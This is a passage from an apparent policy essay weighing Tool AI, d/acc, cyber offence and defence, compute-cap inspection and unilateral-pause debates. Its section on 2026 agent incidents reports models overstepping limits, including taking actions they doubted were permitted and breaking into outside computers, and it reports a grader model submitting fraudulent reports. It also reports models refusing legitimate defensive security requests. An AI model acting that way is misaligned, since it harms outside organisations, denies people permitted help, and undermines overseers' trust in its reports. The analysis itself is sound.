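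One reader asked Tegmark about the many arguments that tools are not really safer than other AI. He replied that a system without a numerical guarantee of control would not meet his standard. As with aircraft and medicines, the company would have to show that its product was safe, rather than regulators having to show it was dangerous. The reader still objected that most people take "tool" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, and that under Tegmark's definition the proposal amounted to little more than building AI safely.

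Putting the burden of proof on companies would still be a substantial change, but it is unclear how many useful systems could pass. A second reader objected that the definition assumes what Tegmark needs to show. People can easily show that they control AlphaFold, because it works in one narrow field. The risk from a general assistant that manages someone's daily affairs is much less obvious, and many customers want one. Another reader asked what would happen to o1, then a new OpenAI reasoning model. Nobody seemed able to give a confident numerical guarantee for it, so Tegmark's standard might ban it and its successors. This would disadvantage any country that adopted the standard alone.

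Other readers doubted that such guarantees were possible. A programmer can state exactly who may open a file, but a proof that a system will not harm anyone would require a precise account of harm and of everything the system might affect. Two people in the field have bet on whether engineers can use formal proofs to design locks that nobody can open illegitimately. The bet is due to be settled in 2027.

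Another objection was that a controllable system can help someone build an uncontrollable one. A harmless assistant might write the code for a dangerous agent if a user asked. Tegmark accepted this and said that reasonable standards would ban entirely unrestricted assistants while allowing more limited ones. He thereby conceded that regulators would have to consider what a model's answers enable other people to do, as well as whether the model itself can be controlled.

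### What agents did in 2026

Published incidents now provide some evidence about agents that work with little supervision. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its models took unauthorised actions. Most occurred in May or June. In some, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether an action was permissible, but the model took it anyway. By 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows* (TechSpot, 2026).

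Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

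The rate of four cases in 481 million is low partly because most of the models probably had no chance to reach an outside system. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and selected only about 2 per cent of the transcripts for closer review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a much higher rate in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

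The nine runs are poor evidence about ordinary customers' agents, because the testers had set a hacking challenge and switched off the safeguards against misuse that normally accompany released models, as they had in the four other cases. The runs are better evidence of what a capable agent may do when it has a hard task and an open connection.

Even so, the incidents support Aguirre's worry about autonomy. Nobody had told the models to harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that autonomy and control are almost opposites, because an autonomous system continues without the human input that control depends on. A person who had to approve each action could have stopped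 these models before they reached anyone else's computer.

The investigations also show how far the laboratories have moved from Tool AI in their own work. An employee would need about 4,000 working years to read all of those 481 million transcripts at one minute each, so Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage had selected. OpenAI uses models to grade other models during training, but Forlini cites Bengio's suggestion that graders which overlook cheating end up rewarding it and making it more common. In OpenAI's most recent case, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports.

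OpenAI responded by cutting off live internet access during training and testing and by monitoring more of what its models do. Supporters of Tool AI recommend limits in the scaffolding like the one on internet access, and it should prevent many similar incidents. But Anthropic's testers also believed their models were offline. A limit outside the model works only if somebody sets it up correctly, and a company can't cut off internet access for customers who buy an agent to use the internet for them.

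### Which versions survive

Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor the baker's program defeats a rule that allows only narrow systems. Specialists can usually test a narrow system's answers. Running AlphaFold in a loop would produce more protein structures, but its output could not determine the program's next step. Branwen's economic argument is the serious objection to this rule, because companies are unlikely to give up general agents unless the law makes them.

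These arguments most weaken the version of the proposal that allows general systems as long as they remain passive. Yudkowsky's argument casts doubt on the claim that passive systems are safe, and Branwen's explains why customers would want more than a passive system. The baker's program shows that passivity can't be a lasting property of a general model, because whether the model stays passive depends on the software around it. A company that runs the model itself can cut off customers who turn it into an agent, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't. Even Bengio's Scientist AI, which might avoid the hidden goals that Yudkowsky feared, would work in the baker's loop.

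None of the three arguments refutes supervised autonomy, which accepts agents from the start. The economic argument still counts against the supervision, because every check takes time and looks less necessary as agents improve. Supervisors must also notice a problem while they can still stop it, but OpenAI did not learn of three of the June incidents until August or September.

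## Whether defence can keep up with attack

An organisation cannot supervise other people's AI agents, so it has to defend itself against those that go wrong or that criminals control. Supporters of d/acc assume that such defences can be good enough even though AI also helps attackers.

### When both sides get stronger

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance between attack and defence can change as spending grows. People often describe the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, it would have to spend $30 million to overcome $10 million. But a country that walls off half its border gains little, because an invading army can go round the end. If the country spends twice as much and closes the gap, the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first.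 France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in 1940 made use of the gap.

The same reasoning applies to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defenders find *D*, each at random. On average:

zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

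Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and the defenders each find ten at random. On average, the attacker has nine zero-days, meaning flaws the defenders haven't found. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it reaches zero. Better tools for everyone therefore help the attacker at first, when the two sides mostly find different flaws, and help the defenders later, when they have found nearly every flaw.

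AI might make the later phase arrive sooner. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that two automated tools may be more likely to find the same flaws than two people working in their own ways, and a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. But defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and AI now helps programmers write a great deal of code.

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defenders have found it. In practice, an attacker can use the flaw until someone writes a repair and users install it. If both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws but the defenders have repaired only 20, the attacker can use 72. That is eight times as many as when both sides had poor tools and the defenders repaired all ten flaws they found.

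The later phase also requires that fully protecting a target stops the attack and that the defender can protect every target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets both conditions, though defence against swarms of drones might.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance much. Weapons have changed enormously over the centuries, yet the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths do not measure the balance, because they depend on how often people choose to attack as well as on how easy it is. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, but no country has used one in war since 1945, largely for fear of retaliation. Fear of retaliation does little to deter an attacker whom nobody can identify.

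### Attacks with no matching defence

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises a more basic problem for d/acc: some attacks may have no affordable defence. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Some people would do it, and no city could shield itself from the blast.

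Bostrom's hypothesis, as reproduced in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause the harm. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another summary, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be more than 1.2 billion people.

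Bostrom thinks the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have shown that it is true. If it is true, d/acc could make many attacks harder and still fail to stop a catastrophic one. Buterin's approach needs dangerous inventions to leave room for defence. Nobody can establish that for every future invention, but we can ask whether known threats leave that room.

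### One missed flaw

Many defenders have to protect everything, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a system has *n* flaws, and the defender has a probability *p* of finding and repairing each one before the attacker does. If one missed flaw is enough for the attacker, the chance that the system stays safe is:

chance of safety = *p*ⁿ

| Number of flaws | Defender is first 95% of the time | Defender is first 99% of the time |
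|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% |

If a system has 20 flaws and the defender wins the race to fix each flaw 95 per cent of the time, an attacker will probably break in. To raise the system's chance of staying safe to 90 per cent, the defender would have to win about 99.5 per cent of the races, or cut the number of flaws to two and keep winning 95 per cent. A hospital can reduce the number of flaws by removing unused programs from its servers, and this works even if the attacker has a better AI.

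Some of the model's assumptions favour attackers. They find every flaw the defender misses, and they need only one. Real networks have layers of defence. If an attacker has to get through three layers, each with 20 flaws, and the defender finds each flaw first 95 per cent of the time, the chance of safety rises from 36 per cent with one layer to 74 per cent, provided that the layers fail independently. A security team may also notice an intruder and restore the system from backups.

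In other ways the model overstates the defender's chances. It leaves out employees who give their passwords to a convincing caller, and users who don't install security updates. It also treats the races as independent, but a defender with too few staff will probably lose many of them at once.

### The head start in computer security

Project Glasswing gave defenders a chance to win those races before attackers had equally good tools. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, while withholding it from the public. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as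 it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went more slowly. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. It was still early in the 90 days the industry customarily allows for repairs, but the backlog kept growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted over 29,000 possible flaws in October, of which people had checked about 6,000.

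The security company VulnCheck gives a bleaker figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Many of the findings may be false alarms or duplicates, though, so the ratio makes maintainers look slower than they are. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which 629, or 12 per cent, were confirmed as patched. That is close to the 14 per cent of serious flaws that maintainers had repaired by May.

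None of these counts covers the whole project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the flaws appearing in the public record. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the early data and complained that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to understand why so few flaws had been patched.

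Companies that own their code seem to repair it faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This is awkward for d/acc because Buterin wants people to depend on open software that no company controls, and it is often nobody's job to repair such software. The public-goods funding he supports could pay maintainers, and Glasswing suggests that their time is now scarcer than the ability to find flaws.

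### What the models add for attackers

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to develop exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Only one of the tests focused explicitly on defence.

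The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. On this evidence, the clearest advance was in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves maintainers from investigating false alarms.

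curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may show what the later phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model looks like. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. That is what one would expect if few flaws were left to find. The search is probably not over, however. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, so up to 15 may have been real.

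The defenders' head start is also short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in performance, including that of Mythos Preview. If they do, seven months is long enough for a well-staffed team to repair a browser, but at the rate seen so far, it is too short to repair most of the open-source software that Anthropic has searched.

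Safeguards meant to stop attackers can slow defenders too. Many security workers found that leading models refused their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less often.

### The test on Zero Energy

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in the institute's earlier tests, nobody deliberately left a way in.

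AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the network to hold for much longer.

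The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a typical run, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice something. The result is therefore strong evidence that good design alone no longer keeps out the best models, but only weak evidence about how well they would do against companies whose staff watch for intruders.

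In September, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and some targets withstood it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two months later, so those targets may not withstand attack for long.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

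For most of 2026, defenders could take comfort in seeing no surge in attacks. In early November the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate.

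Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) says in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers often combined hacking software with cheap open models and exploited no new kinds of weakness. The victims could have used protections that already existed, which reflects badly on how organisations behave but is more encouraging about whether defence is possible.

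Attackers also find AI easier to use than defenders do. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works and can try again if it fails. A defending AI works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the company it is meant to protect, and it may never learn whether it prevented anything. People therefore have to approve its actions, which takes time. The hospital's night-time agent faces this problem.

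So far, well-staffed organisations can repair their own software quickly, but many others are falling behind. The evidence suggests that more powerful AI will help attackers for as long as finding flaws remains much faster than repairing them, but it does not support the claim that attackers are bound to win in computing.

### Replacing the world's codes

In cryptography, one discovery can expose millions of systems at once because they rely on the same mathematics. The codes that protect most internet traffic would fail against a large quantum computer, so governments have begun replacing them with codes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The American standards agency NIST published the first standards for such codes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in August 2024.

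An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once a way to break the code exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. Data are at risk if:

years they must stay secret + years needed to replace the code > years until attackers can break it

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs eight years to replace its encryption, which attackers will be able to break in 15 years. The last records it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until year 33, so they could be exposed for 18 years. Replacing the encryption in two years would reduce that to 12, but no later fix could protect records that someone had already copied.

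Defenders have replacement codes, but nobody has proved that the mathematics behind them is secure. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate replacement that did not use lattices, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI that is good at mathematics could find more such weaknesses, so organisations should build systems that let them change codes again quickly.

### Proofs that rule out flaws

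In September 2026, Buterin argued that AI-written proofs of correctness favour defenders. In the model above, a faster search for flaws raises *p*, whereas formal verification can reduce *n* by ruling out whole classes of flaw.

The best-known working example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research centre NICTA, published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Later proofs covered how it keeps programs apart. In a project for DARPA, the American military's research agency, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Security testers started with control of one of the helicopter's less important programs but could not reach the flight controls.

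The obstacle was the amount of labour. The work took around 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Linux has more than 30 million lines of code. At the same rate per line of code, a similar proof for Linux would take almost 70,000 person-years, assuming someone could specify precisely what all of Linux should do.

AI can now do much of this labour. Models can write difficult mathematical proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts. The checker either accepts or rejects each proof, which gives a defending AI the clear signal that Chismon says it usually lacks. The AI can also try thousands of times without touching a live system. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but they do have to read the statement it proves.

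A proof about a program relies on assumptions about things outside the program. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that let programs read data they should not have seen. A proof that assumes the processor works correctly cannot rule out such flaws. A correct implementation of an encryption method also does not help if someone breaks the mathematics behind it. And proofs do not protect the old, unverified software that hospitals and factories will keep using for years.

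The experience with seL4 supports Buterin's argument for verifying small components that many other programs rely on. If a hospital's systems ran on such components, an attacker who controlled its booking program might be unable to reach its ventilators. The experience with seL4 does not yet show that anyone can verify the hospital's whole network.

### Why biology is slower

Defences can be deployed faster in software than in the physical world. Software companies can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but vaccinating a billion people takes a billion doses, and someone has to install every air filter.

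The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first Covid vaccines took about three times as long, and poor countries waited even longer for supplies. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

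If cases in an outbreak double every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive, one case becomes about a million before then. If cleaner air and masks stretch the doubling time to ten days, it becomes about 1,000. A vaccine that arrived in 50 days would also limit the total to about 1,000 without those measures, and to 32 with them. AI might help to plan faster trials, but factories would still have to make the doses.

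Cleaner air could help from the first day of an outbreak if the equipment is already installed. A country that fitted filters or ultraviolet lamps in 5 per cent of its buildings each year would need 20 years to reach them all. It would gain some protection much sooner if it began with hospitals, schools and public transport, where infections spread easily.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but their reasoning suggests which defences to favour. Nobody can list every virus that an attacker might make and prepare a vaccine for each. But diseases spread in only a few ways, such as through air, water, food and touch. Air filters therefore reduce *n* much as a proof does in software, by dealing with every airborne virus at once. They are less complete than a proof, because filtering the air only makes infection less likely.

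Attackers face physical obstacles too. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. A company can update those checks almost as easily as other software, but the checks don't stop a buyer who finds a supplier that skips them.

Restrictions on AI models may not add much lasting protection. In October 2026 AISI reported on a safeguard that removes dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The method was effective and selective, but its effects might not survive further training. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, controlling access to the original tools will achieve less.

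Biology is probably the most serious candidate for Bostrom's black ball, because an engineered disease might let a few people cause enormous harm. But an infection takes days to pass from one person to the next, and people can interrupt its spread, which they could not do with a nuclear blast. The Covid vaccines and decades of experience with ventilation show that biological defences can work. Most of the world has not yet put these defences in place, and AI cannot make up for that once an outbreak has begun.

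## Who would hold power and who would enforce the limits

Even a defensive measure may need somebody to enforce it, because a company that sells synthetic DNA without checking orders can undo the caution of all its competitors. Tool AI needs much stronger enforcement. If one laboratory builds AGI, the policy fails even if every other laboratory obeys it, so somebody must be able to stop any laboratory in any country. Supporters of d/acc distrust anyone with that much authority, but spreading capability widely will give some of it to dangerous people.

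### Lock-in and proliferation

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*, Allison Duettmann, the Foresight Institute's chief executive, compares centralised and decentralised AI development. She worries mainly that centralised development could let one company or government lock in its own values. Societies have improved partly because different groups tried different ways of living and learned from one another. An empire that had gained unbeatable AI in 1750 might have kept slavery legal for ever. Duettmann thinks it very unlikely that anyone today would choose the right values at the first attempt.

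Decentralised development makes lock-in less likely but spreads dangerous abilities. Duettmann accepts that AI may let far more people, with far less money, develop technologies that could destroy civilisation. She thinks humanity has been lucky to have survived so far, and that nobody knows whether AI will favour attackers in the short run. But decentralisation would also mean that more people examine each system, and she says AI companies have found some of their products' biggest flaws only after releasing them.

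Duettmann's interviewer suggested centralising as little as possible. Companies would compete, national governments would regulate them, and a world body would deal only with extreme dangers, such as new weapons and AI that improves itself. Duettmann was sceptical because she thought power-seeking people would compete to run such a body, outsiders could threaten even its honest officials, and its remit would probably grow. She added that if the United States led the effort, China or Russia might attack before the body became strong enough to control them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post about projects the Foresight Institute would like to fund, argues that one organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many organisations would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily.

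The risks of a central body depend on whether it builds AGI or only prevents others from building it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging the West's projects and tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Aguirre's regulators would have no AGI, so they might take bribes or exempt their own country's army, but they could not use a superintelligence to impose their values on everyone. Corruption and a growing remit are therefore stronger objections to Tool AI than lock-in, provided the regulators never build AGI themselves.

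### Agreeing on limits without a world regulator

Duettmann would prefer many parties to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop for now. Each developer would test its models and produce cryptographic evidence of the results, which the other parties could check without seeing the models. For instance, a laboratory might prove that a new model scored below an agreed limit on a virology test while keeping everything else secret. The parties could revise the limits as technology changed, and a committee from civil society could have a say in them.

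Duettmann's precedent is ThinThread, a prototype that the US National Security Agency developed to monitor telephone data. Analysts saw only encrypted records until something suspicious triggered an alarm. She says it did very well in tests, but the agency dropped it, so cryptography can limit what officials see only if they agree to use it.

Evidence about one model also doesn't help detect a second model that the laboratory has kept secret. When the interviewer asked how a company could prove that it had no hidden training run, Duettmann agreed that this was an unsolved technical problem. She hopes imperfect checks would build enough trust for people to develop better ones. Even perfect checks would only expose violations, and somebody would still have to cut off the offender's chips, customers or electricity.

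### How inspectors could check a compute cap

Counting chips is one way to look for hidden training runs, because a very large run needs a great many of them and few companies make them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes a system that combines records of chips with records of training. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.)

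Inspectors would begin with a register of advanced chips. Manufacturers would report every sale and owners every resale, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there. How many chips they need to track depends on the cap. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but real training might achieve 40 per cent of that. For Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP:

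chips needed = 10²⁷ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × seconds of training)

A developer who wanted to reach the cap in 100 days would need about 290,000 H100s. With cooling, the chips might use 400 megawatts, roughly as much as 300,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice that demand, and the building would probably be visible in satellite images.

Next, inspectors would find out what the chips were doing. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory, and inspectors retrieve a random sample. If a secret run takes up a share *f* of all the chips' working time and inspectors check *n* snapshots:

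chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the run takes up 1 per cent of the time, 300 snapshots give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If it takes up 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, though the run is also ten times smaller.

The developer would then have to explain each snapshot with a training report containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors could repeat a short, randomly chosen part of the training and check whether they got the same parameters, allowing for small rounding differences. They could also add up the computing in the whole report and check the total against the cap. If they worked in a secure building, no rival would need to see the model.

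The most obvious weakness is unregistered chips. Companies sold a great many before any register existed, and smugglers move others. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq before 1991, when they visited the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. A developer could also divide a training run among several smaller data centres. This is harder to do efficiently, but Google has trained its Gemini models across more than one site.

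Some kinds of training are hard to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do for paying customers, so inspectors who looked only at the type of work might not notice the training. They would also struggle to apply Aguirre's rule that a small model's computing total includes the computing behind any larger model that taught it, because a developer could secretly buy training material from a foreign laboratory and leave it out of the report.

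These checks could probably catch a huge new training run in a country that admits inspectors. They would be much weaker against a government that refused entry, and the other governments would then have to choose between sanctions, force and giving up the cap.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

No government has such a system, and in the autumn of 2026 several writers argued about what AI companies and their employees should do without one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposed a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). As he defines it, companies that take alignment seriously should stop work, their employees should resign and countries should restrict AI, even if they expect everyone else to keep racing.

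The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out Alexander's argument before criticising it. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He supports working for it but thinks it probably won't happen. His Plan C covers the alternatives, which rely on careful companies staying ahead of careless ones. He argues that Plan C becomes less likely to work if the careful companies close and their safety researchers leave.

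Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose Plan A has a 20 per cent chance of being adopted and succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is. Otherwise Plan C is used, and it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The overall chance of success is 58 per cent. If SURA raised Plan A's chance of adoption to 30 per cent but cut Plan C's success rate to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 48 per cent. If it cut Plan C's success rate only to 48 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 61 per cent.

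Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope lies in Plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he tentatively expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. He argues that racing uses up valuable time and that people who resign and raise the alarm get results. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came days before Amodei called for a slower pace, which fits that claim but doesn't prove it. Mowshowitz also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

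In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander chose a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose some time but keep its researchers and its chance to compete. Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do would be easier for companies to make. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies rarely do.

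### Buterin's reply

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), Buterin describes Plan C in four steps. The companies that care about alignment build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They use the pause to make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin finds Plan C far more thoughtful than the jingoism of an American entrepreneur he also quotes, but he thinks that in practice both amount to the same belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build dangerous AI first. He claims only "medium confidence" in his argument.

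Buterin bases his moral objection on an essay of Alexander's about symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people, while logical argument is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons the principle of favouring asymmetric weapons, because a race rewards whoever is fastest and every company in it can believe it deserves to win. He suggests that in most conflicts both sides may have good reason to think they are right, so people who impose their own idea of justice can look much like selfish people. He blames a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.

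Buterin also has practical objections, summarised in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Plan C assumes that people can align a very powerful system and separate its capabilities from its safety, and that the leading company can stay in control under intense pressure. If each of three companies considered itself the careful one, it might treat the others' progress as a threat. The companies would become more secretive and trust fewer people, until a small group of executives, advisers and officials made the decisions. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds his concern that an American plan to share the profits of AI might give most of the world's people no legal claim to anything.

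The Plan C that EconoTimes describes is more forceful than Buterin's four steps because the leader also halts development worldwide. Companies can pause by agreement, but halting a foreign laboratory would take a government's power or an AI strong enough to defeat it. Both versions also depend on how far ahead the leader is. If less careful developers are only four to seven months behind, as open-weight models recently were in cyber skills, the safety work has to fit into about half a year.

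*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should then surrender. He argues that war is evil, but that nobody should ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

Ben Pace replies with a different comparison. In it, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

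Mexico's government might arrest both groups, but Ukraine can't call on anyone with that power over Russia. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest where no authority can restrain the less careful companies, and it weakens if governments learn to verify and enforce limits. This means it is also partly an argument for building the enforcement Aguirre wants.

### Open weights and divided control

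Buterin would rather reduce the advantage of the leading companies than help the best of them win. He wants many organisations to have defensive AI, so that none has a decisive lead. He is also sympathetic to developers of open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. American critics accuse some of their developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Buterin doesn't take the label "distillation attackers" seriously and wants people to judge these developers individually.

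A published model gives its users independence. If a hospital in Nairobi runs a Chinese model on its own machines, neither Beijing nor an American company can switch it off. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that if two countries and a few companies dominated the market less, they would be less able to exploit other people's dependence on them, though this might create new risks. But the strongest open models need expensive equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100 GPUs just to hold it in memory. A hospital or a criminal gang might be able to afford that, but few households could.

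The gang can also remove the model's safeguards, often easily, as Hedlin points out. This makes it hard to apply the same rules to open and closed models. According to *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), a hostile blog post, Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and says it has never advocated a ban on open ones. The post calls the company's position a ban in all but name. The company can add filters it controls to a closed model that fails a test, but the developer of an open model that fails may have no safe way to publish it.

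The tests would therefore ban only dangerous open models, but these may soon include the best ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Alexander's blog, says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others have signed a letter in favour of open weights. Many of them have commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who runs a model.

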